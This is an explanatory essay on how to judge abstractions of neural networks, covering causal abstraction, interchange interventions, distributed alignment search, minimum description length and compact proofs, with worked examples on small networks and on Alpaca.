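# What makes a good abstraction of a neural network, and whether it can be defined

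## Why a neural network needs a simpler description

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through many small arithmetic steps. It is made of units, also called neurons, arranged in layers. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a number called a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. It usually then applies a simple function to the sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The result, called the unit's activation, depends on the input, but the weights stay fixed after training. Developers set the weights indirectly, by designing a training procedure that adjusts them until the outputs fit the examples. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases developers do not understand what the finished network does inside.

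*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a network small enough to work through on paper. It has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and two units in the middle. The first unit computes 0.94 times the first input minus 0.34 times the second. The second unit computes 0.34 times the first input plus 0.94 times the second. The output is the sum of the two units minus 1.8, and anything above zero counts as "true". On the input (1, 1), the units are 0.60 and 1.28, so the output is 0.08, or "true". On (0, 1), they are −0.34 and 0.94, so the output is −1.2, or "false". The other two inputs also give "false". The network therefore computes the logical operation "and", but a reader who has only the weights must do this arithmetic to find that out.

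With four possible inputs, the arithmetic takes a minute. Nobody can do this for a language model, which has billions of weights and no practical limit on its inputs. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that, in one sense, researchers already know every low-level causal fact about such a model, because the weights and activations account for everything it does. They still don't understand the principles behind its behaviour, even though they can measure and change any quantity in the network exactly, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy.

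### What full access did for a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested that expectation on a system whose workings engineers know completely. They took the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64, whose wiring others had reconstructed from photographs of the chip. It has 3,510 transistors of the main type, each a tiny electrical switch. A simulation tracked every transistor and wire while the chip started up one of three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall), and it produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording then analysed these data with the standard methods of neuroscience.

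One method Jonas and Kording tried was the lesion study, in which a researcher damages a part and looks for what goes wrong. They forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether each of three games still got as far as drawing its first frame. Damaging 1,565 of the transistors made no difference, and damaging any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. A further 186 each stopped exactly one game. Jonas and Kording say it would be grossly misleading to conclude that some of these are Donkey Kong transistors, because the transistors belong to simple parts such as adders, and no part of the chip is specialised for any game.

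Other methods failed less obviously. Some transistors switched at rates that varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, much as some neurons in the visual system respond to light, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording show is directly related to brightness. A statistical method that condensed the whole chip's activity into six signals did better. Some of the six matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. These are real features of the chip, but knowing that they exist does not explain how it computes.

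An engineer would explain that the chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. If the instruction is to add, the chip sends the contents of two registers (small stores that hold one byte each) to an arithmetic unit and keeps the result. Then it fetches the next instruction. No analysis in the study came close to producing this description, even with complete data.

The study only examined the chip starting its games, not playing them, and Jonas and Kording say they would have learned more from experiments that isolated a single operation. They add that anyone who already knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one. This last point seems the most useful for neural networks, because it suggests that somebody has to propose the higher-level description before the data can confirm or refute it. Networks are also a harder case because nobody designed the inside of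 a trained network, and we don't know whether it has a tidy description. The 6502 was bound to have one because people designed it in modules.

### Abstraction and idealisation

The engineer's account of the chip is an abstraction, which is a description of a system that leaves out some of its detail and keeps the rest consistent. Computing has many abstractions. Suppose a program contains a line that adds the tax to the price of an item. In machine code, the instructions that the processor carries out, that line becomes several steps, which load a number from memory into a register, add another number to it, and store the result. A row of one-bit adders inside the arithmetic unit does the addition, and each adder produces one binary digit of the sum and a carry for its neighbour. An adder consists of logic gates, such as the NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both its inputs are 1. A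 gate consists of a few transistors.

The line of the program leaves out the gates, and a chip with quite different gates could run the same line. But the line agrees with the levels below it. Reading the two numbers off the transistors and adding them on paper gives the same answer as letting the transistors add them and reading off the result. An abstraction can also leave out part of the behaviour. "The total is odd if exactly one of the two numbers is odd" leaves out the size of the total, but it is still correct for whole numbers.

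*Moving Targets and Models of Nothing* (Stuart and Kozlov, 2024) describes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's distinction between abstraction and idealisation, which still dominates the philosophical literature. An abstract description "leaves out a lot", whereas an idealised one "fictionalizes". A physicist who ignores air resistance when calculating the fall of a bowling ball states something false because it is convenient and nearly right. The programmer's claim that the 6502 "adds two numbers" can be an idealisation too. Its registers hold nothing above 255, so 200 plus 100 leaves 44 in the register and a carry. The claim is exact for sums up to 255 but wrong for larger ones unless the programmer handles the carry.

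A simplified account of a neural network can omit detail and still be accurate about what it covers. An account that idealises the network will be wrong on some inputs, and its user needs to know which ones. Geiger and colleagues think a simple account is unlikely to match a network perfectly when the network has learned a complex real-world task. If they are right, most of the accounts that researchers propose for large networks will be slightly false as well as incomplete, and a standard for good abstractions has to specify how much error is acceptable.

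### Three levels of description

The usual terms for levels of description come from David Marr, whose book on vision appeared in 1982. Marr distinguished the computational level (what problem the system solves), the algorithmic level (what procedure it uses) and the implementational level (what physical parts carry out the procedure). For the arithmetic unit, the computational level is addition, the algorithmic level is digit-by-digit addition with carries, and the implementational level is gates and transistors.

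Knowing what a network computes does not tell us how it computes it. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would probably add the numbers in the ordinary way and subtract 12. The network instead learned a procedure that gives the same answers using the Fourier transform, which expresses quantities as combinations of waves. Researchers understood this procedure only in retrospect.

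Most of the accounts people now propose for neural networks are at Marr's second level. *Causal Abstraction* explicitly places the field there, between the weights and the input-output behaviour. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) argues that recent methods let researchers study finished models as systems of representations and algorithms. Earlier work often described what single neurons respond to, which is closer to the third level.

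The levels are less distinct than the scheme suggests. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, and that some cognitive scientists further divide the middle level into the algorithm and the architecture that runs it. The line between the computational and algorithmic levels is also unclear. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes networks whose parts seem to solve modular addition in different ways, but which share a more abstract procedure. The paper's title calls this procedure an algorithm, while its text assigns it to the computational level. On this account, researchers had disagreed about these networks partly because they compared them at different levels without saying so. "The algorithm" of a network is therefore ambiguous unless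 one specifies how much detail it should include.

### Interventions and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is the field that looks for such accounts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) describe it as the search for the causal mechanisms behind a model's behaviour, where a mechanism is a set of parts and activities organised so that they produce the thing being explained. Sharkey and colleagues add a practical test, by which someone understands a network's decisions if knowing the mechanism lets them predict its behaviour or achieve some other goal with it. Researchers often proceed by reverse engineering, breaking the network into components, proposing a role for each, and then checking the proposals.

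They check this with interventions, which set some part of a system to a chosen value and let everything downstream run as usual. In the small "and" network above, the input (0, 1) gives the first unit a value of −0.34, and the network's answer is "false". Setting that unit to 1.34 and leaving the rest alone raises the output from −1.2 to 0.48, which changes the answer to "true". This shows that the unit's value affects the answer, which a correlation between the two could not show. But the lesions in the microprocessor study were also interventions, and they were misleading. An intervention is informative when it tests a definite prediction about what the part does, more specific than that something will break.

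A circuit is a part of the network that researchers propose is responsible for one particular behaviour. It typically consists of components in successive layers and the connections between them. Researchers who propose a circuit are claiming that the rest of the network can be ignored for that behaviour. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often treat patterns spread across many neurons as the components, rather than single neurons, but they disagree about which patterns to use.

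### A task with a known solution

A proposed account is easiest to judge on a task that people can solve for themselves. Researchers have repeatedly used hierarchical equality, a task that psychologists devised to test reasoning about relations. The input consists of four objects in two pairs. The correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" if only one does. So A, A, B, B and A, B, C, D both give "true", but A, B, C, C gives "false". A network receives each object as a list of numbers. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) uses four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5 for each object, and two objects are equal only if all four numbers agree.

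The obvious procedure for this task is to compare the first two objects, compare the last two, and then check whether the two comparisons gave the same result. Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network that answered perfectly, even on objects that were not in its training data. Perfect answers don't show that the network uses this procedure, because two others they describe are also right on every input. One works out only whether the first pair matches and leaves everything else to the final step. The other keeps the identity of the first object until the final step. Since all three procedures always give the same answers, testing the network's outputs cannot show which one it uses. According to *Causal Abstraction*, the weights of a network trained on this task also provide no insight into whether it implements the obvious procedure.

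Anyone who claims that it does therefore needs a further standard for what makes one account of a network better than another that fits the same behaviour. Can anyone state that standard as a definition that applies to networks in general?

One answer to what makes an abstraction of a neural network good is that it preserves cause and effect, so that a change to part of the network has the result that the matching change in the abstraction predicts. Researchers call this relation causal abstraction. A second answer is that a good abstraction is short and still predicts what the network does. A third is that the network has natural divisions, which Sharkey and colleagues, borrowing from Plato, call "joints", and that a good abstraction follows them. Williams and colleagues doubt that any single division of a network is the true one, and would judge an abstraction by how well it serves the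 purpose at hand. Sceptics argue that no general definition of a good abstraction is available, whichever of these standards one prefers. Others reply that research can go on without one, provided that researchers have partial criteria good enough to identify bad abstractions.

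## The view that a good abstraction preserves cause and effect

James Woodward, a philosopher of science, argued in 2003 that to explain an event is to find what made a difference to it. If a fuse blew because someone plugged in a heater, it would not have blown without the heater, and anyone who knows this can stop it from happening again. A good explanation lets its user work out what would have happened if things had been different. Geiger, Harding and Icard apply this account to computation in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). They treat the statement that a child or a network solves a task with a certain algorithm as a claim about causes. It means that parts of the system play the roles of the algorithm's intermediate results, and that changing one of those parts would change the answer in the way the algorithm predicts.

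This lets researchers choose between the three procedures for hierarchical equality, which store different intermediate results. If a network computes whether the first pair matches, an experimenter can find that result inside the network, reverse it, and see the final answer reverse. This isn't possible if the network only carries the first object's identity forward, because it never computes whether the first pair matches. *Causal Abstraction* argues that claims about networks should face stricter experimental tests than claims about the weather or the brain, because researchers can examine and change a network's internals so precisely.

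### Causal models and exact transformations

Geiger, Harding and Icard compare a network with an algorithm by writing both as causal models. A causal model consists of variables, each with a set of possible values and a mechanism, which is a rule that computes the variable's value from the values of others. In a network, the variables are the inputs and the units, and the mechanisms are the weighted sums.

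For hierarchical equality on objects that can only be 0 or 1, the obvious algorithm is a circuit with seven variables. The inputs are A1, A2, A3 and A4. B1 is 1 if A1 equals A2 and 0 otherwise, and B2 does the same for A3 and A4. C is 1, meaning "same", if B1 equals B2, and 0, meaning "different", otherwise. On the input (0, 0, 0, 1), B1 is 1, B2 is 0 and C is 0. If an experimenter intervenes to hold B2 at 1, that value replaces B2's mechanism, so the answer on this input changes to "same" and A3 and A4 no longer affect the answer.

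The central definition says when a high-level model H, such as this circuit, is a consistent description of a low-level model L, such as a network. It requires that

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

i is an intervention on the network, and L_i is the network with that intervention in place. Run gives the values of all the variables once the model has finished computing. The function τ (tau) translates a complete state of the network into a state of the high-level model, and ω (omega) translates an intervention on the network into the matching intervention on the high-level model. The left side is the result of intervening on the network, running it, and translating the final state. The right side is the result of translating the intervention, applying it to the high-level model, and running that model. The two sides must agree for every intervention that ω translates. Some network states and interventions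 may have no translation, but every state of the high-level model, and every intervention under consideration there, must be the translation of at least one in the network. If one intervention on the network includes another, its translation must also include the other's translation.

Researchers call such a pair of translations an exact transformation. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein et al., 2017) introduced the idea for causal models in general. *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024) gives an example of a description that fails the test, an old model in which total cholesterol affects heart disease. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, HDL and LDL, which affect the heart differently. Raising either kind by the same amount translates into the same rise in the total, so the high-level model makes one prediction for both changes, and that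 prediction will be wrong for at least one of them.

### Grouping the variables of a small network

Beckers and Halpern objected in 2019 that this definition is too loose. According to *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024), they argued that a convenient choice of probabilities and permitted interventions can hide large differences between two models. They proposed stricter definitions that depend only on the models' equations. One of these, constructive abstraction, captures the common intuition that an abstraction lumps details together. It divides the low-level variables into separate groups, one for each high-level variable and one for the variables left out. A function then computes each high-level variable's value from the values in its group. The high-level model is a constructive abstraction if these functions together produce an exact transformation.

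Geiger, Harding and Icard built a small network by hand to show this. It has four inputs, two layers of four units, and one output. Every unit, including the output, replaces negative values with zero, a rule known as ReLU. In the first layer, the first unit computes the first input minus the second, and the second unit computes the second input minus the first. The third and fourth units do the same for the third and fourth inputs. Both units for a pair of inputs are 0 if the inputs match, and one of them is 1 if they don't.

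Let d1 be the sum of the first two units and d2 the sum of the other two, so that each is 0 if its pair matches and 1 if it doesn't. The second layer computes d1 − d2, d2 − d1, d1 and d2, again replacing negative values with zero. The output is the sum of these four numbers, weighted by 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99. An output of 0 means "same", and anything above 0 means "different".

| First pair | Second pair | Output before ReLU | Answer |
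|---|---|---|---|
| match | match | 0 | same |
| match | unequal | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | different |
| unequal | match | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | different |
| unequal | unequal | 0 − 1.98 = −1.98 | same |

The last two weights must be negative, because with +0.99 two unequal pairs would give 1.98 and the answer would be "different". They must also be slightly smaller than 1 in size, because with −1 a single unequal pair would give exactly 0, which means "same".

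The circuit's variable B1 corresponds to the first two units of the network's first layer, and its value is 1 when they are equal. B2 corresponds to the other two units. No variable corresponds to the second layer. The test is an interchange intervention, which replaces part of the network's internal state with the state it would have had on another input. The input the network is processing is called the base, and the input that supplies the replacement is called the source.

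Suppose the base is (0, 0, 0, 1) and the source is (1, 0, 0, 0). On the base, the first layer is (0, 0, 0, 1) and the answer is "different". On the source, the first two units are 1 and 0. Copying these into the base run makes the first layer (1, 0, 0, 1), as it would be for two unequal pairs. The output before ReLU is −1.98, so the answer becomes "same". In the circuit, the matching intervention sets B1 to 0, its value on the source. B2 is already 0, so C becomes 1, which also means "same".

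This swap allows 256 choices of base and source, but checking the four rows of the table covers them all. Everything after the first layer depends only on d1 and d2, so every swap leads to one of those rows, and the circuit matches the network on each. The circuit is therefore a constructive abstraction of the network.

A poor choice of groups would have failed. For example, the first unit alone cannot carry B1. That unit is 0 both when the first pair is (0, 0) and when it is (0, 1), but B1 is 1 in one case and 0 in the other, so no function can turn the unit's value into B1.

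The agreement also fails in some states that no input produces. For example, no input makes the first two units both 1. If an experimenter set both to 1 and the second pair matched, the network's output would be 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, or "different". But the two units would be equal, so by the rule above B1 would be 1 and the circuit would output "same". Geiger, Harding and Icard note that constructive abstraction only concerns interventions that keep to what happens in the model on actual inputs. Causal abstraction in this form therefore does not guarantee agreement when a network is forced into a state it never normally reaches.

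The example shows three ways of leaving out detail. The circuit leaves out the second layer, combines two units into one variable, and merges the settings (1, 0) and (0, 1) into one value, "unequal". *Causal Abstraction* proves that every grouping of this kind is a combination of these three operations. Merging values can also improve an explanation, as in an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A bird that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson card. Saying that it pecked because the card was crimson would be misleading, since it would have pecked at a scarlet one too. Saying that it pecked because the card was red gives less detail but a better idea of what would have changed the bird's behaviour.

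### Translation, and what it means to implement an algorithm

Trained networks rarely keep each intermediate result in its own group of units. Even the two-unit network for "and" doesn't. One hypothesis is that its first unit stores the first input and its second unit stores the second. If that were right, copying the first unit's value from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1) would make the network compute "true and true". But the first unit becomes 0.60 while the second stays at 0.94, so the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, or "false".

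Geiger and colleagues explain that the network does contain both inputs, but the weights rotate them by 20 degrees, so each unit holds a mixture of the two. Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees gives two new coordinates that exactly match the inputs. If the experimenter swaps the first coordinate and then reapplies the original rotation, the units become 0.60 and 1.28, the output is 0.08, and the answer is "true", as predicted. The hypothesis failed at first only because it assumed that the units were the right variables.

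A change of variables that loses no information is called a translation. The rotation is one, because it is reversible. An intervention on a translated variable can be a complicated operation on the original units, so the theory has to specify which operations count as interventions. *Causal Abstraction* requires them to behave like ordinary interventions: the order must not matter when they change different variables, and the later one must override the earlier when they change the same variable. Setting individual digits of a number meets these requirements, even though the number is a single variable. For example, setting the tens digit of 345 to 7 and the units digit to 2 gives 372 in either order.

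Geiger, Harding and Icard define a system as implementing an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system. This formalizes an older idea, from the philosopher David Chalmers and others, that a system implements a computation by mirroring the computation's causal structure. The definition depends on which translations are permitted, which might be only rotations, all linear functions, or any translation at all.

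That choice matters, as a second circuit for hierarchical equality described by Geiger, Harding and Icard shows. The circuit stores whether the first pair matches, and it also stores the final answer, which it computes directly from all four inputs. It doesn't store whether the second pair matches, but that can be recovered, because the second pair matches exactly when the two stored values are equal. A translation can therefore replace the stored answer with the second comparison, which turns this circuit into the three-gate one. Under this translation, making the first comparison come out "unequal" is awkward, because the experimenter has to fix the first stored value at 0 and also rewire the second so that it is 1 exactly when the second pair is unequal.

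Many people would deny that the second circuit uses the three-gate algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to say that it does, because the translation lets us control the circuit perfectly in the algorithm's terms. They attribute the contrary intuition to ideas about what makes a good explanation, which they think takes more than implementation. They hold this view knowing that, with no limit on translations, nearly every network implements every algorithm, as a theorem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* shows. It seems to me that this tidy definition gives up a lot, because separating good accounts from bad ones then depends mostly on which translations are permitted.

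### Distributed alignment search

Nobody knows the right translation for a trained network in advance. Geiger and colleagues proposed distributed alignment search as a method for finding one.

1. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer of the network that might hold its intermediate results, and a number of coordinates to set aside for each result.
2. For many pairs of base and source inputs, the researcher works out what the algorithm would answer if one of its intermediate results came from the source and everything else from the base.
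3. A computer runs the network on both inputs and rotates the activations of the chosen layer. It copies the chosen coordinates from the source to the base, undoes the rotation, and lets the rest of the network run.
4. It compares the network's answer with the algorithm's and adjusts the rotation to bring them closer, by the same kind of gradual correction that trains networks. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.
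5. The final score is the interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classes this as a "what-then-where" strategy, because the researcher first guesses the algorithm and then looks for where it is in the network. The search can't find an algorithm that nobody has thought of.

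Geiger and colleagues tried it on networks that had learned hierarchical equality. With 16 units per layer, the algorithm that makes both comparisons reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer, where chance is about 0.50. A search through groups of unrotated units reached only 0.60, and the unrotated grouping closest to the learned rotation scored 0.73. The algorithm that carries the identity of the first object forward never scored above 0.55. These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the search's training data.

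The third algorithm, which makes only the first comparison and leaves the rest to the end, is harder to rule out. In a network with 32 units per layer, it scored 0.99, the same as the algorithm with both comparisons. The theory predicts this because the third algorithm is an abstraction of the fuller one. A high IIA can count against the first-object algorithm, but it is no reason to prefer the more detailed of two algorithms that both fit.

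A second experiment shows that a perfect score can be misleading. Geiger and colleagues studied a version of BERT, a 2018 language model, that judged whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car", because a taxi is a car. A negation reverses the direction of such inferences. An algorithm with one variable for the relation between the two words and another for negation reached an IIA of 1.00. But the researchers could split the part of the network that seemed to hold the relation into the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The network apparently stored the two words at that point and had not yet computed their relation. The same check on the hierarchical equality network scored 0.51, so that network does seem to store whether two objects match.

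Geiger and colleagues also ran the search on random, untrained networks that solved hierarchical equality no better than chance. It found nothing in small networks. IIA rose when the layer was far wider than the 16-number input, because a wide layer contains many accidental patterns that the search can use.

### Price comparison in Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a general-purpose language model with seven billion weights. They asked it to say "yes" only if a price lay between two limits, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and it answered correctly 85 per cent of the time. Their version of the search learned how many coordinates to assign to each variable, which earlier researchers had to set by hand. They compared four algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly.

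| Algorithm | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Check the lower limit, leave the rest to the end | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Check both limits, then combine the results | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Find the midpoint and measure the distance from it | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Carry both limits forward as one interval | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The contrast between the algorithms is sharper when their scores are compared with those from random rotations. The search improves on random rotations by 0.36 to 0.40 for the first two algorithms, but by only 0.10 to 0.12 for the last two. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca checks the limits. They found the results of these checks most clearly in the middle layers, at one position in the text, and each result took up only 5 to 10 per cent of the dimensions. As in the equality experiment, the two successful algorithms are compatible, since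 the first is the second with one check left out.

A search with 16.8 million adjustable numbers might succeed by accident, so Wu and colleagues repeated it on an untrained model of the same design. The best score there was 69 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for always giving the most common answer. That apparent success vanished when they changed the inputs or the instructions, whereas the rotation they had found in Alpaca kept working. They caution that a perfect IIA would identify a correct causal structure, but perhaps not the only one. A low IIA doesn't prove that an algorithm is absent, because the search may have missed it or the network may store it in a form that no rotation reveals.

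Alpaca is now an old, small model, and researchers have since applied such linear methods much more widely. Geiger, Harding and Icard list studies of arithmetic, factual recall, syntax and the tracking of which property belongs to which object. These studies all assume that networks store variables along directions in the space of activations, an assumption known as the linear representation hypothesis. It sometimes fails in small networks. Csordás and colleagues found in 2024 that small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, can store a symbol's identity in the direction of an activation pattern and the symbol's position in the pattern's size. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no such case in a large pretrained language model. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general search, which can learn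 any reversible function instead of a rotation and sets aside some coordinates for activity that doesn't affect behaviour.

### Accounts that nearly fit

An exact transformation either holds or fails, and none of the Alpaca scores is perfect, so *Causal Abstraction* defines an approximate version. It requires a measure of how similar two high-level states are, a set of interventions with a probability for each, and a way of summarising the results, such as an average. These give a single number, and the account counts as good enough if that number passes a chosen threshold. IIA is the version in which two states are similar if they have the same output, and the summary is the average.

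An example with rounding shows how much depends on these choices. Suppose a machine adds whole numbers, and a simplified account of it rounds every number down to a multiple of ten. For 17 plus 25, the machine gives 42, which rounds down to 40, but the account adds 10 and 20 and gives 30. The account is 10 too low whenever the final digits add up to ten or more. If all pairs of final digits are equally likely, it is exactly right 55 per cent of the time, off by 4.5 on average and off by 10 at worst. If the machine receives only multiples of ten, the account is always right.

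On this view, faithfulness, meaning how closely an account matches what the network does inside, is therefore a matter of degree and can be measured in more than one way. *Causal Abstraction* treats this as an advantage. For example, someone concerned with safety might demand a perfect match on a few dangerous inputs and tolerate errors elsewhere. The paper also argues that many existing methods fit the same framework, including causal scrubbing, which tests a hypothesis by swapping activations that should be interchangeable if the hypothesis is correct. LIME, which approximates a network's outputs near one input with a simple model, fits the framework only in a minimal sense because it treats the network as a single step from input to output. Two networks with the same outputs but different workings therefore receive the same explanation.

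A common framework still doesn't determine which abstraction to choose. Every network is an exact abstraction of itself, and so is a table of its inputs and outputs, but neither is the kind of account researchers are looking for. Rubenstein and colleagues said in 2017 that they had given no criterion for choosing among exact transformations, and suggested studying the trade-off between a model's accuracy and its complexity.

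The problem is sharper when the simplest account is slightly wrong. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that follows the three-gate circuit except on one unusual pair of objects, which it treats as matching when they don't. A modified circuit that included this exception would fit the network exactly, but by its standard the network has made no mistake. The original circuit lets us say that the network answered wrongly because it misrepresented the pair. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the original may explain more despite its error, partly because it is simpler and because a habit of preferring simpler algorithms may lead to better predictions.

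## The view that a good abstraction is a short description that still predicts

Geiger, Harding and Icard mention simplicity as one reason to prefer a slightly wrong account. Other researchers hold that a good abstraction must both be short and leave few mistakes to correct. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) used this idea in *Real Patterns* to decide when a pattern in data is real. His main concern was whether people really have beliefs, but he began with a much simpler case, a picture made of dots.

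### A noisy bar code in bits

Dennett's picture has ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, which makes five black bars. His program then changes some of the dots at random. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, one per dot. The sender could instead describe the bars and then correct the dots that don't fit. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

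If 1 per cent of the dots have the wrong colour, there are nine to correct. Picking out one of 900 positions takes 10 bits, so a list of the nine takes 90. At 10 per cent, the same kind of list takes 900 bits and saves nothing. A better code exploits the fact that most dots are right. By a standard result of information theory, if a share p of the dots is wrong at random, the best code needs on average

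900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

bits to correct them. For p = 0.1, the bracket is 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469, which gives 422 bits. Dennett does no such calculation, but it shows how the saving shrinks as the noise grows. The last column below assumes that describing the bars takes 50 bits.

| Wrong dots | Bits to correct them | Total, with the bars |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 123 |
| 10% | 422 | 472 |
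| 25% | 730 | 780 |
| 50% | 900 | 950 |

When half the dots are wrong, the description is longer than the list. By Dennett's standard the picture then contains no bar code, even though the same program produced it.

The description length of an account of a neural network is the number of bits needed to state the high-level model plus the number needed to correct the model's errors. Under the minimum description length principle, the best account is the one with the smallest total. This rules out a complete table of the network's inputs and outputs, which has no errors but is enormously long. It also rules out "the network always answers yes", which is very short but needs constant correction.

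The principle rates two descriptions about equally for the network that follows the three-gate circuit except on one unusual pair of objects. One is the original circuit plus a correction for that pair, and the other is a modified circuit with the exception built in. The exception adds about the same length to each. If the network instead misread every pair that contained a certain object, one extra clause in the circuit would replace many corrections, so the modified circuit would give the shorter description.

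### Rival patterns in the same data

Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses the plain bar code and expects to be wrong a third of the time. Brown has noticed some regularity in what Jones treats as noise. His pattern is much more complicated but wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Both make money, so both patterns are real. Brown says his is better, and Jones replies that his own is easier to use and lets him place more bets. Dennett thinks the choice between them depends on practical matters, such as how dangerous errors are and how much calculation is feasible.

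The two-part measure is stricter. For 900 dots, correcting Jones's errors takes about 823 bits if he is wrong 33 per cent of the time, and correcting Brown's takes about 258. Brown's account is therefore shorter overall unless his pattern takes at least 565 more bits to state than Jones's. But this result depends on counting a bit of theory the same as a bit of correction, and it leaves out Jones's point about speed. Someone who cares about speed, or about one kind of error more than another, could reasonably reject it.

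Dennett's next example, the Game of Life, is closer to a neural network. It is a grid of cells that switch on and off in steps, following a single rule about each cell's eight neighbours. Applying the rule to every cell predicts the grid perfectly. But some groups of cells behave like objects. A "glider" is a group of five cells that moves diagonally across the grid, and one can predict where it will go without working through the cells, as long as nothing hits it. Dennett points out that a large enough arrangement of such objects, something like ten trillion cells, could play chess. Someone who realised that it was playing chess could often predict its next move by looking for a good one. That prediction is riskier than applying the rule, but a person can make it in their head.

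### Shorter proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used the trade-off between brevity and error as a test. They trained 151 small one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses a mechanism called attention to bring information from other positions in a sequence to the current one. The networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average.

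In the proposed account, a network attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but these are rarely the largest of four.

Gross and colleagues then asked how much this account helps in proving that a network is accurate. The length of a proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it. Without the account, the only option is to run the network on all 64⁴ inputs, nearly 17 million of them. Someone who knows how the parts of the network combine can check only the sequences with at most three different numbers, because a network that is right on these must also be right on the sequences that mix them. Still shorter proofs use the rest of the account to replace parts of the network with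 simple approximations, and assume the worst about whatever the approximations leave out.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences of up to three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole account | about 2 million | 70.2% |

On this test, an account is better if it allows a shorter proof of the same guarantee or a higher guarantee from a proof of the same length. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs generally guaranteed less. They also compared 151 networks using proofs of the same length. Some of the short proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to, and the guarantees were higher for networks where this assumption is closer to the truth. For the strategy with the clearest trend, the accuracy of the assumption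 accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation in the guarantees. This is good evidence that the test detects how well an account fits the inside of a network, although only for very simple networks.

The main obstacle is noise. Each approximation leaves a small error, and because nobody knows how the errors combine, the proof has to allow for all of them adding up in the worst direction, though in practice they mostly don't. Approximating each of several matrices separately made the worst-case error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small, which would make the problem worse in deeper networks. They also say they learned nothing fundamentally new about the networks from their proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists two later papers that use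 the method, by Wilson Wu and others (2024) and Louis Jaburi and others (2025), and recommends it for testing causal explanations, however researchers find them.

### Dividing up the weights

A proof can grade an account only once somebody has proposed one. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, use description length to look for the parts of a network in the first place. They treat all its weights as one long list of numbers and write that list as a sum of other lists, called components. They want three things from the components, which they derive from the minimum description length principle:

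1. The components must add up to the network's weights.
2. Any one input should need as few of them as possible.
3. Each component should be simple. Braun and colleagues measure this by rank, which for a matrix of weights is the number of independent directions it can write to. A rank-one matrix reads one pattern of activation and writes one pattern.

They call the first requirement faithfulness. It is stricter than asking for the same behaviour, because networks with different weights can behave identically. A neuron-by-neuron description is also faithful, but it is needlessly long.

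Braun and colleagues tested their method on a network that squeezes five inputs through two units and then tries to recover them. Its weights form a table with two rows and five columns, one column per input. In the training data, most inputs are zero most of the time. When only one input is active, only its column matters, so the natural components are the five columns, which add up to the table and each have rank one. Standard ways of factoring a matrix can't find them, because they give at most two parts for a table with two rows. The method found all five. Their directions were almost exactly right (an average similarity of 0.998, where 1 is perfect), but they were about 11 per cent too small. In a harder test, on a network with 50 neurons that had learned to approximate 100 functions, the method found a component for each function, although some components also contributed to another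 function.

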